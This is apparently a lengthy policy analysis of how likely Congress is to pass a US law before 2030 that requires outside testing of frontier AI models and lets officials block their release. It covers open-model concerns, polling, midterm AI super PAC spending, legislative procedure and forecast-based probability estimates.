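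That draft fits a different version of the charge, made by critics on the left. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules either. Karpf accepts that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but asks why the industry should police itself, especially when Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to go public. Because these critics fear weak rules rather than the strict ones Sacks fears, they could join him in defeating a bill the companies had written but would not join him in opposing a strong one.

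### Developers and users of open models

Days before the employees' letter, nearly every major technology company signed a letter urging the Trump administration to protect open-source AI, according to The AI Daily Brief. The companies' letter, as quoted by Willison, described open models as part of "a long tradition of learning from, building upon, and improving existing technologies".

People who download a model's weights can inspect it, adapt it and run it on their own computers without sending private data elsewhere. A small business can build a product on such a model knowing that no supplier will withdraw it. These users see a federal veto as a threat because a developer who releases weights cannot satisfy a regulator in the same way as one who hosts its model.

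For a sufficiently capable open model, a duty to ask permission before release could amount to a ban. If testers found that Heron, a hypothetical model made by Northlake, could break into a water utility, Northlake could keep it on its own servers, add a filter for hacking requests and watch for suspicious users. But if Northlake published the weights, anyone could remove the filter. A regulator would therefore have to judge the open version by what it can do without safeguards, and improving the filter would not change the result.

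Supporters of open models add that a US law would hold back American developers while Chinese laboratories kept releasing models. They argue that American businesses would then build on the Chinese models, and the law would do little to improve safety.

Checking a model before release matters most for open models, because nobody can recall them. A regulator could reduce the conflict with open developers by comparing each new model with those already available to download. If Heron were no better at hacking than an existing open model, blocking it would achieve almost nothing, so officials should allow its release. This rule would let American open developers keep up with Chinese ones, though not overtake them in the most dangerous abilities. A high spending threshold would protect university groups and small companies, whose models cost far less to train.

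Anthropic did not sign the open-source letter. Three days later it published its own position, in which Amodei warned of cyberattacks and biological attacks but wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". These statements are compatible, but they don't settle what Anthropic would want a regulator to do with an open Heron. Sponsors of the main bills will soon have to address that question. Exempting open models would leave the releases that are hardest to undo outside the regulator's control, but including them risks opposition from most of the technology industry.

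### What voters want

Polls show that Americans support AI regulation, but provide much less evidence of support for a federal power to block AI releases. In spring 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 adults whether they preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if this slowed development, or to develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. About 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed. This shows general support for regulation, which a transparency law with no blocking power would satisfy.

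A survey of 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute in autumn 2025 came closer to the question of approval, finding that 64% thought superhuman AI should be developed only after it was proven safe and controllable, or never. But the institute campaigns for strict rules and later signed the September letter to the Senate. The question also concerned a hypothetical technology and did not mention a federal agency. People who agree that dangerous AI should wait may not want officials in the Trump administration, or the next one, to decide which chatbot they can use.

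In NBC's exit poll for the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote (Gage, 2026, *The AI factions*), a high share for a subject that hardly featured in earlier elections. However, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #85*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, that more voters cited other issues, including corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war. They consider it unclear how strongly AI affected the results.

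The exit poll also combined two subjects, so a voter who blames a data centre for a higher electricity bill gives the same answer as one who fears a rogue model. On the same day, voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. This anger can make members of Congress more eager to be seen acting on AI, but a vote to restrict data centres might satisfy these voters just as well as a vote to test frontier models.

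### Campaign money

Two networks of political committees, made up largely of super PACs, fought over AI in the midterms. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The main figures come from Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, and from Gage, who uses data to 6 November from a tracker by the publication Transformer.

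| | For lighter regulation | For stronger safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| **Main network** | Leading the Future | Public First |
| **Prominent backers** | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic, Dario Amodei |
| **Spent by all AI-focused committees on this side** | $27.9 million | $44.4 million |
| **Spent on Alex Bores in New York** | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

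The $44.4 million total also includes populist committees that campaign against data centres. Other counts suggest a smaller gap between the sides. Tech Influence Watch, run by the writer Molly White, puts total AI spending at $79 million. White's site Citation Needed attributes $37.6 million to the Leading the Future network alone.

Leading the Future wants one national rulebook that overrides state laws. Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans gave $75 million, about 93% of the $80.8 million its network raised. In February, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to a nonprofit linked to Public First (WYSU, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's donations on elections, and that Amodei personally gave $1 million to the Public First network.

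The largest contest was a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, lost to Micah Lasher even though more outside AI money supported him than opposed him. Adam Kovacevich, who leads a technology trade group, told Fortune (2026) that the safety side had wanted to claim it had elected a champion of AI regulation. Bores's loss prevented that, but the industry gained little because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) found no sign that the result would deter future candidates from doing the same.

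The networks mostly avoided close races after that. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections, according to Sledge. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Tomorrow Together, a committee that supports rules for AI and data centres, was on the winning side in all six races in which it spent money.

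These results are weaker evidence about AI policy than both sides would like. Democrats did well nationally (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), and most Republicans in the closest races lost regardless of which AI network had supported them. The advertisements often didn't mention AI, so voters persuaded by those ads were not expressing an opinion on frontier models. Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. One praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", while another called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior".

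White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by crypto and AI money had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be called. This popular statistic mainly measures crypto's failure, because the crypto industry supplied about $170 million of the two industries' total, by the count in White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026).

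Political money can influence Congress without winning many races if members fear it will be used against them. By that measure, the industry's opponents of regulation are weaker than they were in January. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million, enough to campaign against a few members who vote in 2027 for federal power to block releases, but those members now have an example from South Carolina of how to attack an opponent for having the donors' support.

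## The route through Congress and the president

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, so from January 2027 a bill on frontier AI will no longer need Republican leaders to schedule a vote. It will still need votes from at least four Republican senators and, until 20 January 2029, either President Trump's acceptance or enough votes to override his veto.

### The points where a bill can stop

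Democrats had won at least 259 of the 435 House seats by 2 December, with three races uncalled (Skinner, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*, 2026). Their majority is the largest since 1992, according to ABC News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026). They also took nine Senate seats from Republicans, the most in almost 70 years (Associated Press, *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats*, 2026). That gives the Democratic caucus 56 of 100 senators in the 120th Congress (Altimari and Lesniewski, *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska*, 2026).

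The vote totals below assume that every member votes.

| Step | What it takes | Who controls it from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| **Introduction** | One member | Any member |
| **Committee** | A chair willing to hold a vote, then a majority | Democratic chairs, probably including Maria Cantwell (Senate Commerce) and Frank Pallone (House Energy and Commerce) |
| **House floor** | 218 votes | A Democratic Speaker, probably Hakeem Jeffries |
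| **Ending debate in the Senate** | 60 votes | Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, with at least 4 Republicans |
| **One text for both chambers** | A majority in each, and 60 senators again if opponents resist | Leaders and committee chairs |
| **Signature** | The president | Donald Trump, until 20 January 2029 |
| **Override of a veto** | 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate | Democrats, with 28 to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators |

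Most bills never leave committee because the chair doesn't put them on the agenda. The House floor should be the easiest step for a bill that Democratic leaders want. It could pass even if 41 Democrats and every Republican voted against it.

The Senate is harder, because a minority can prolong debate on a bill until 60 senators vote to end it. At least four Republicans have shown interest in the subject. Josh Hawley co-wrote the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. John Kennedy of Louisiana was about to introduce a "kill switch" bill in mid-September (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Ted Cruz and John Thune, the outgoing majority leader, took part in the September talks on a power to block unsafe models.

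These four do not want the same law. Cruz and Thune wanted to override state AI laws, while Hawley fought the 2025 moratorium on them, so a deal that wins Cruz's support could lose Hawley's. Thune's support would help the most because other Republicans could follow him without much political risk.

The arithmetic also assumes that all 56 members of the Democratic caucus vote together. Some may not want Trump's Commerce Secretary to decide which models Americans can use, especially after the June ban on Anthropic's models. Bernie Sanders, who wants a ban on superintelligence, might find a testing law too weak.

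Democrats could abolish the 60-vote rule with a simple majority, as both parties have done for judicial nominations, but this would do little to help an AI bill before 2029. Trump could veto a bill that passed with no Republican support, and a bill he was willing to sign could probably attract four Republicans anyway.

The two chambers would then have to agree on one text. A Senate version written to win Republican votes would probably override some state laws, including California's. California elects more House Democrats than any other state, and some of them might vote against the bill. House leaders could replace those votes with votes from Republicans who want a national rule, but only if they were willing to pass a major bill against part of their own party.

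### The record so far

Committees have approved many AI bills, but few have become law. On 31 July 2024, the Senate Commerce Committee approved ten with support from both parties. Mintz's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024) correctly predicted that they were unlikely to pass before that Congress ended. The House Science Committee approved nine more in September, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2024).

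One of the Senate bills, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, became law in May 2025 after its sponsors reintroduced it. It makes websites remove intimate images published without consent, including AI fakes. Another, the Future of AI Innovation Act, would have given the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, a basis in statute (Axios, 2024), but Congress let it lapse. Cantwell and three colleagues from both parties reintroduced it in early 2026 (Senator Hickenlooper's office, *Hickenlooper, Bipartisan Senators Reintroduce Bill to Accelerate AI Innovation, Strengthen U.S. Leadership*, 2026). This bill has bipartisan sponsors and mainly authorises a voluntary testing body, yet it has failed to pass for more than two years. A bill that lets officials block products worth billions of dollars will face far more opposition.

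The 2026 record is similar. By August, no broad federal AI framework had left committee in either chamber, although the White House had given Congress a blueprint in March (Lewistown Sentinel, 2026). Saxena (2026) counted eleven AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer, none of which had reached the House floor by 17 September. One measure under discussion at the time would require transparency, incident reporting and outside audits from developers of advanced AI.

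That week, on 16 September, the House voted to make state utility regulators consider charging data centres the full cost of the new power they need. Later that month News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs as the only AI-related action Congress could plausibly take before the election. Higher electricity bills are a familiar problem with an obvious cause, so members can vote on them without first agreeing on what makes a model dangerous.

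Neither chamber has since voted on the bipartisan Senate bill that Gold expected in September or on the three December proposals. The best argument against extrapolating from this record is that different people will soon control the agenda.

### Which committee gets the bill

AI affects trade, weapons, energy and employment, so several committees can claim jurisdiction over it. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, which Schumer helped lead in 2023 and 2024, observed that the technology "does not neatly fall into the jurisdiction of any single committee". A sponsor can influence which committee gets a bill by choosing which agency the bill names. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Primer for Congress* (2025) lists NIST among the agencies that Senate Commerce oversees, so a bill that relied on CAISI, which is part of NIST, would normally go there. If the Energy Department ran the tests,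 as in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the energy committee would have a claim too.

In the House, the Science Committee handles NIST, while Energy and Commerce handles most regulation of business. The Speaker can send a bill to both committees and set deadlines, and may need to if neither chair wants to give way. On AI, Pallone has recently focused on data centres. In July he wrote that the country might need a moratorium on them if Congress did not limit their effects on power bills, air and water. His committee could easily spend much of 2027 on that subject.

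Several Democratic senators would rather create a new committee. On 29 September, Ben Ray Luján called for a bipartisan select committee on AI (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Ruben Gallego wants one from the start of the next Congress (Senator Gallego's office, *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*). In a letter of 19 November, John Hickenlooper proposed a committee that would complement the existing ones (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026).

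The letter was addressed to the two candidates for majority leader, Schumer and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland. Van Hollen had made AI regulation a key part of his campaign, according to *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer* (Popli, 2026). He replied with a plan for a joint House-Senate committee, a larger role for existing committees, and bipartisan legislation requiring independent evaluation of leading AI companies, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026).

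Schumer beat Van Hollen in the election for Senate majority leader on 1 December, and both men said they were ready to work together (ABC News, *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen*, 2026). Van Hollen got 12 votes, by Lee's count (*The Senators Who Voted for Van Hollen Over Schumer*, 2026). Those senators may have backed him for many reasons, but Schumer now has a reason to show progress on an issue Van Hollen used against him.

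A new committee would help only if the Senate let it send bills to the floor. Many select committees can only investigate and recommend. The Senate would also have to pass a resolution creating the committee, choose its members and hire staff, which could take months. Cantwell might resist losing jurisdiction over frontier AI just as she prepares to chair the Commerce Committee. A joint committee would also need the House's agreement. To pass a law before 2030, it would be quicker for the existing committees to handle the bill and a new one to hold the hearings.

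In 2023, Schumer conducted much of the Senate's work on AI behind closed doors. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) calls this a consequential mistake. The meetings led to a roadmap but no binding rules for frontier developers. Private talks can still be useful for trading votes, but a law that can block releases will have to survive in court, and public hearings give the government evidence of why Congress passed it.

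In early October, Cantwell published a comprehensive framework for dealing with "catastrophic" AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. She had earlier responded to the White House blueprint by saying she was "committed to developing a federal standard that works". A chair who has published her own plan is unlikely to keep the subject off the committee's agenda. But a bill would have to specify who must prove what before the government blocks a model, which a framework can leave open.

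Senate Democrats have also promised less than the four-part test requires. Hickenlooper asks for a "robust third-party evaluation ecosystem" and Van Hollen for mandatory evaluation with liability, but neither plan expressly includes a federal power to stop a release. A Democratic Senate could therefore keep its promises on AI safety with a law that fails condition (d).

### A separate bill or part of the defence act

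A stand-alone AI bill needs days of scarce Senate floor time, and senators can vote against it without giving up anything else. Congress could instead attach AI provisions to the annual National Defense Authorization Act. It has passed one every year for more than six decades, and members who dislike one provision usually still vote for the whole bill. Mintz suggested in 2024 that Schumer might do something similar by attaching AI provisions to must-pass legislation.

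Congress has passed important regulation in defence acts before. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June, was part of one. The defence act for fiscal year 2021 included a national AI research programme and required millions of companies to report their true owners to the Treasury. Trump vetoed that act for other reasons, and Congress overrode him by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate, the only override of his first term.

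The defence act has limits as a vehicle. The leaders of the Armed Services committees drop provisions that could stop it from passing, and they normally want the consent of the committees that handle the subject. House Republican leaders met this resistance in 2025, when they could not get preemption of state AI laws into the act. Any added provision also has to be fairly short, because negotiators settle hundreds of others in the same few weeks.

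A few pages in the defence act could make CAISI's tests compulsory and let the Commerce Secretary halt a model based on the results. National security would be a natural justification for tests of hacking and weapons knowledge. The MONITOR Act's licensing system, with a new regulator and private evaluators, would fit much less well in the defence act. The most promising route is probably for a committee to hold hearings on a separate bill, the House to pass it, and negotiators then to add an agreed version to the defence act.

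### Why the budget procedure doesn't fit

The Senate can pass some budget bills by a simple majority under a procedure called reconciliation. Republicans used it in July 2025 to pass a large package by 51 votes to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie (*AI Legislative Update*, 2025). With 56 seats, Democrats could pass such a bill without any Republican votes.

But reconciliation is for taxes and spending. Under the Byrd rule, any senator can object to a provision whose effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to its purpose, and keeping the provision in the bill then takes 60 votes. The rule is strict enough that in 2021 the Senate's parliamentarian advised that a higher minimum wage broke it, even though the Congressional Budget Office had estimated that the increase would add billions of dollars to the deficit.

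A power to forbid the release of a model would almost certainly break the rule too. Fines would bring in some money, but that would plainly not be their main purpose. MultiState's *Congress’ Plan to Break Up the Patchwork of State AI Laws* describes the freeze on state AI laws, which Cruz connected to the budget in 2025 by tying it to broadband money. This approach works against states because they want federal grants. Frontier developers don't depend on grants, so Congress would have little to withhold from them.

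Congress could instead put a heavy tax on sales of untested models. The tax might survive the Byrd rule, but a company willing to pay it could still release its model, so the law would not meet condition (d). Reconciliation is better suited to funding CAISI's staff and computers. The president can also veto a reconciliation bill like any other.

### Would Trump sign it?

Trump's conduct gives some reason to think he would sign a blocking law. His administration took two Anthropic models off the market and asked OpenAI to limit a third, so he evidently has no principled objection to the federal government stopping a release. He signed both the June order on testing and the September accord with developers. The TAKE IT DOWN Act shows that he will sign rules for technology companies when they are popular and narrow. A blocking law could also increase his power, since his Commerce Secretary would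 use it.

Trump also needs Congress to override state AI laws. Six months after his December 2025 order against them, states were passing more such laws, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Democrats will control which bills reach the floor. A bill that combined preemption with a narrow power to stop dangerous models would let him claim a victory where his order has largely failed.

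Strong evidence also suggests that Trump would not sign the bill. The June order expressly disclaims mandatory licensing, and David Sacks, who still advises Trump, has campaigned against federal approval of models for more than a year. A statute would also take away some of the freedom the administration had in June. The bill would come from a Democratic Congress that hopes to use AI safety in the 2028 election. Hickenlooper's letter describes the next two years as an "audition" for voters.

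Whether Trump signed a bill would probably depend on its details. He would very likely veto a licensing law like MONITOR, particularly if it created a regulator he could not control and left state laws alone. He might well sign a bill that gave his Commerce Secretary an emergency power and set a national rule overriding state laws. A bill's arrival on his desk would be some evidence that he would sign it, because it would have won over at least four Republican senators, who would probably have asked the White House for its view before they voted.

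A bill can also become law without the president's signature if Congress is in session and he does not veto it within ten days. This option would suit a president who disliked a popular bill but did not want to be blamed for an AI disaster after vetoing it.

Democrats would probably fail to override a veto of a separate AI bill. Congress has overridden only slightly more than a hundred vetoes, and eleven Republican senators would have to vote against their president on a question where he claims expertise in national security. Congress could override a veto of the defence act much more easily, as it did in 2021, but negotiators would probably remove the AI provision first if Trump threatened a veto.

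### The timetable for duties that begin before 2030

With the SAFE AI Act's delay of 18 months, Congress would have to enact the law by about 1 July 2028 for its duties to apply before 2030. Working backwards from there gives a rough schedule:

| Step | Latest realistic date |
|---|---|
| Main duties begin | End of 2029 |
| President signs | About 1 July 2028 |
| Both chambers pass the same text | Mid-June 2028 |
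| Senate passes its version | April or May 2028 |
| House passes its version | January or February 2028 |
| Committees finish | Autumn 2027 |
| Sponsors introduce the bill | Spring 2027 |

Congress can work at this speed. President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act, which rewrote financial regulation after the 2008 crisis, about 13 months after his administration proposed it. But Obama wanted that law, and his party had close to 60 Senate seats. The last months of the schedule for an AI law also fall in a presidential election year, when senators are campaigning and neither party likes to give the other an achievement.

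The deadline is earlier for a provision in the defence act. Presidents have recently signed the act in December, so a provision in the fiscal year 2028 act would probably become law in December 2027. With an 18-month delay, its duties would begin in June 2029. The same delay in the next year's act would postpone them to about June 2030, which is too late. To use the defence act and have compulsory evaluation begin before 2030, supporters would therefore need to pass the provision by December 2027 or shorten the delay. With a six-month delay, a law signed as late as June 2029 would take effect in time.

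If the law only has to be enacted before 2030, Congress could attach it to any of three defence acts after 2026, in December 2027, 2028 and 2029. It could also pass the law in the first year of a new presidency.

### The first eleven months of 2029

Nobody knows who will take office on 20 January 2029, but several people often mentioned as possible candidates have a record on AI.

Among Republicans, Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". That was before the incidents and bans of 2026, and the administration has since moved towards testing. Hawley wants compulsory federal testing and has proposed that Congress consider permanent oversight.

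Among Democrats, Gavin Newsom signed California's transparency law and its 2026 law on independent assessment of models, but he vetoed the broader bill with a "kill switch" requirement. JB Pritzker signed the first state law to require outside audits. Gallego wants a select committee. Pete Buttigieg wrote in 2025 that the country was still underreacting to AI. Any of them would probably sign a moderate blocking law if Congress passed one, but they might not make it a priority in their first year, when new presidents usually have time for only two or three big laws.

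The major laws of recent presidents' first years mostly concerned taxes and spending. George W. Bush signed a tax cut in 2001, Obama a stimulus in 2009, Trump a tax cut in 2017, and Biden a relief package and an infrastructure law in 2021. Obama's two major regulatory laws, on health insurance and finance, slipped into his second year despite his large majorities in Congress. A frontier AI law that started from nothing in January 2029 would probably slip into 2030 too.

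A bill taken up in 2029 would have much better odds if sponsors in the 120th Congress had already negotiated the text and learned who supported it. President George H. W. Bush vetoed family-leave bills in 1990 and 1992. Congress passed family leave again when Bill Clinton took office, and he signed it on 5 February 1993, 16 days into his term. An AI bill that Trump vetoed, or that fell a few votes short in the Senate in 2028, could return just as quickly under a sympathetic president.

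This tempts Democrats to wait. If they expect to win the presidency, they may prefer a strong law in 2029 to a weak one that overrides state rules in 2027. That plan would depend on winning the election, keeping both chambers, and either finding 60 Senate votes or abolishing the rule that requires them. Many safety advocates would also object to two more years without compulsory tests while models keep improving. But Democrats who expect to get a stronger law later will bargain harder now, which makes a deal with Trump somewhat less likely.

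The defence act for fiscal year 2030 would be the last good opportunity. The acts for fiscal years 2022 to 2026 all became law between 18 and 27 December. But the act for 2021 became law only on New Year's Day, when the Senate overrode Trump's veto, and the same schedule for the 2030 act would miss the deadline by a day.

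## Estimating the probability before 2030

The probability that the United States enacts such a law before 2030 is about 23% on the broad reading, which counts any law that requires outside testing before release and lets a federal body block the model. It is about 7% on the strict reading, which counts only licensing. Both figures come from multiplying subjective probabilities about what Congress and the president will do, so a reasonable person could arrive at estimates half as high or nearly twice as high.

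### Outside forecasts

No public forecast uses the four-part test, but several ask about something close to it. Three are on Metaculus, a site that combines its users' predictions:

- Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power* (2025) asks about a veto over the deployment of frontier AI before 2028. That is two years before the deadline used here, but the wording does not demand a statute or any testing.
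- Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025) tracks a question on whether a federal law, regulation or executive order will mandate safety checks for AI models before 20 January 2029. Checks without a veto would be enough.
- The user sandman (2025), in *Will any frontier model be released in 2029 without a third-party evaluation*, asks about tests for dangerous capabilities. If every developer arranged such tests voluntarily, the answer would be no without any law.

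Manifold, where people bet with play money, has a question closer to the four-part test, *When will a national law be in force in the US*. The law must require some form of safety evaluation or licensing that could in principle stop a model. However, an executive order that survives a change of party in the White House also counts, and a law must be in force rather than just enacted. Manifold's *Will the US require a license to develop frontier AI models* is about permission to build a model, not to release one. Its *Will the US implement testing and evaluation requirements for frontier AI models* requires tests and independent audits but not the power to block a release. Any government "policy" can count for either of these two questions, so neither requires Congress to act.

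Other questions cover only 2026. Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* attracted by far the most forecasters. Under its rules, the statute or order must impose at least one new safety duty on private developers or deployers of general-purpose models. A duty to report incidents would be enough. The voluntary order of June 2026 imposed no such duty. Manifold's question of the same name uses the same rules.

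ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027* records a price from Polymarket, and its *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026* records one from Kalshi. People bet real money on both exchanges. Kalshi's rules are so broad that a law barring companies from using chatbots to deal with customers would count, as would a specific ban on exporting chatbots.

| Question | Site | Date of figure | Participants | Probability |
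|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal veto over frontier models before 2028 | Metaculus | October 2025 | 128 | 10% |
| Mandatory safety checks before 20 January 2029 | Metaculus | October 2025 | 114 | 25% |
| A frontier model released in 2029 without outside evaluation | Metaculus | October 2025 | 49 | 60% |
| Law or lasting order in force before 2030 | Manifold | – | 4 | 66% |
| Licence to develop frontier models by 2028 | Manifold | April 2026 | 22 | 44% |
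| Required tests and audits by 2028 | Manifold | – | 6 | 82% |
| Safety statute or executive order in 2026 | Metaculus | Summer 2026 | 820 | 21% |
| The same | Manifold | 2026 | 34 | 26% |
| AI safety bill before 2027 | Polymarket | 3 June 2026 | $99,000 traded | 9% |
| AI regulation by 1 January 2027 | Kalshi | 3 June 2026 | $7,100 traded | 17% |

The Manifold figures for later years deserve little weight. The market with four traders gives a 66% chance of a law in force before 2030 but a 69% chance of one before 2029. These can't both be right, because any law that meets the earlier date also meets the later one.

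Small groups of forecasters have also greatly overestimated the chance of federal AI legislation before. Metaculus' *Will the US pass a federal bill on AI regulation* once showed a 65% chance of a bill passing before 2026, based on 25 forecasters, but had fallen to 5% by August 2025. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation* covered binding federal rules for AI systems by the same date. It closed at 1%, and no such law passed.

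*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) surveyed 24 American specialists over three rounds in January and February 2025. They thought comprehensive federal measures were unlikely within five to ten years, and had grown more sceptical about most of the options by the last round. They considered mandatory audits and mandatory safety standards among the least promising. But they answered more than a year before the government took Anthropic's models off the market, and before any bill in Congress combined testing with a power to block release.

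The most useful outside forecast is probably the 10% chance of a veto before 2028, because the question is similar to this one and more than a hundred people answered it. That forecast covered about 27 months, and the same yearly rate would give about 13% over the 37 months from December 2026 to the end of 2029. The estimate should be higher than 13%, because the forecasters did not know about the incidents of 2026, the Democratic victory in November or the three December bills, all of which make a law more likely.

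### Laws that required approval before sale or use

Congress has given federal bodies the power to require evaluation of other technologies and block their release. The third column shows the years from the first serious bill to enactment, though which bill counts as the first serious one is partly a matter of opinion.

| Law | What prompted it | Time taken | What Congress weakened or left out |
|---|---|---|---|
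| **Aircraft, 1926** | Crashes, and an industry that wanted federal rules to reassure passengers and insurers | About 5 years | Flying within a single state needed no federal licence |
| **Drugs, 1938** | A medicine made with a poisonous solvent, which killed more than 100 people in autumn 1937 | 5 years | Approval was automatic if the government did not object, and makers did not have to prove that a drug worked |
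| **Civil nuclear power, 1954** | Companies that wanted to build reactors, which an earlier law had reserved for the government | 4 months | The agency that licensed reactors also had to promote them |
| **Drugs, 1962** | Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, mostly in Europe | 18 months | Limits on drug patents, which the sponsor had wanted in order to lower prices |
| **Medical devices, 1976** | Serious infections from the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device | About 9 years | Only the riskiest devices needed full approval, and many that resembled older ones avoided it |

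Three of the five laws followed a disaster, but in each case Congress already had a bill. The drug bill of 1933 had been stuck for more than four years when the poisoned medicine reached the market, and President Roosevelt signed the law a little over nine months later. The original bill dealt with false labels, adulteration and advertising. Congress added the review of new drugs only after the deaths. A disaster can therefore strengthen a bill as well as speed up its passage. Congress could add a blocking power to an AI transparency bill in the same way.

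The aircraft and nuclear laws passed because the industry wanted them, and some AI developers now want a law too. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for limits on AI within hours of one another on 30 November 2026. Dario Amodei's new plan would let the government block releases as well as training, so a law based on it could satisfy condition (d). But the 1954 nuclear law gave companies something valuable, because they could not own a reactor without a licence. AI companies can already release their models, and the protection Congress can offer them from state laws and unexplained letters is worth less.

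If Congress copied any of these laws for AI, the new law would fail the four-part test, because none of them generally requires someone other than the manufacturer to do the testing. The list also leaves out failed campaigns, which makes approval laws look more likely than they are. For example, President Kennedy asked Congress in 1962 to make companies prove that cosmetics were safe before selling them, but cosmetics other than colour additives still need no federal approval.

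Even the successful campaigns would often have missed a deadline like this one. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their testing bill in September 2025. If Congress took five years to pass an AI law, as it did with aircraft and the first drug law, the president would sign it in September 2030, nine months after the deadline.

### Why the general success rate of bills misleads

About 2% of the bills introduced in recent Congresses have become law. At that rate, the SAFE AI Act would have almost no chance of passing.

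The share of bills that become law is low because members introduce thousands of bills that they do not expect to pass, often to please a group of voters or to start a discussion. It also counts a bill as a failure if its text becomes law inside another bill, such as the annual defence authorization act. This estimate needs the chance that at least one bill passes, which is higher than the chance for any single bill. If ten bills each had an independent 2% chance, there would be an 18% chance that at least one became law. For ten frontier AI bills with the same individual chances, the combined chance would be lower, because they would face the same senators and the same president and would mostly fail together.

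The enactment rate for AI bills alone is no better. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) showed only one enacted law on 3 August, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but the law firm chooses which bills to include, so a rate calculated from the tracker depends on that choice.

### The steps and the inputs

A better method is to estimate the probability of each step in passing a law, assuming that the earlier steps have succeeded. The percentages below are judgements based on the evidence about votes, vetoes and bargaining in the previous section.

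1. The House passes a bill on the safety of frontier models. Any serious bill counts at this point, including one that only requires transparency.
2. The Senate passes it too, and the chambers agree on a text.
3. The bill becomes law, with the president's signature, without it, or over a veto.
4. The enacted text still contains both a required outside evaluation before release and a power to block the model. For the strict reading, it has to be a licensing law.

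This estimate splits the years before 2030 into two periods because a new president takes office on 20 January 2029. It leaves out the last weeks of the outgoing Congress, which add very little to the probability.

| Step | 2027 to 20 January 2029: low / central / high | Rest of 2029: low / central / high |
|---|---|---|
| **House passes a bill** | 60% / 75% / 90% | 25% / 45% / 65% |
| **Senate passes it** | 30% / 50% / 70% | 25% / 45% / 65% |
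| **It becomes law** | 40% / 60% / 75% | 60% / 80% / 95% |
| **Both powers survive (broad)** | 30% / 50% / 70% | 35% / 55% / 75% |
| **It is a licensing law (strict)** | 3% / 10% / 25% | 5% / 15% / 30% |

**House.** Democratic leaders will have votes to spare and voters who care about AI, so 75% seems fair for the first window. The low estimate applies if committees spend their time on data centres or Democrats quarrel over state laws, and the high estimate applies if the Speaker makes frontier AI a priority. VandeHei and Allen point out that Congress had passed nothing eleven weeks after Amodei's first appeal for regulation, but that is a short time, especially around an election. The central estimate for 2029 is much lower because nobody knows which party will control the House and new presidents usually begin with taxes and spending. It would be 65% if a bill had narrowly failed in 2028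 and sponsors could bring it back, or 25% if they had to start again.

At least four Republican senators must agree in the first window, and the ones who have shown interest want different things. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) called consensus on federal AI rules "almost unimaginable this year", and none has emerged so far in 2026. But the Republican leader spent part of September discussing a blocking power. An even chance of Senate passage reflects both facts. The low figure applies if neither party gives way on preemption, and the high figure applies if the September deal is revived. The range for 2029 is similar, but allows for a shorter window and an unknown majority.

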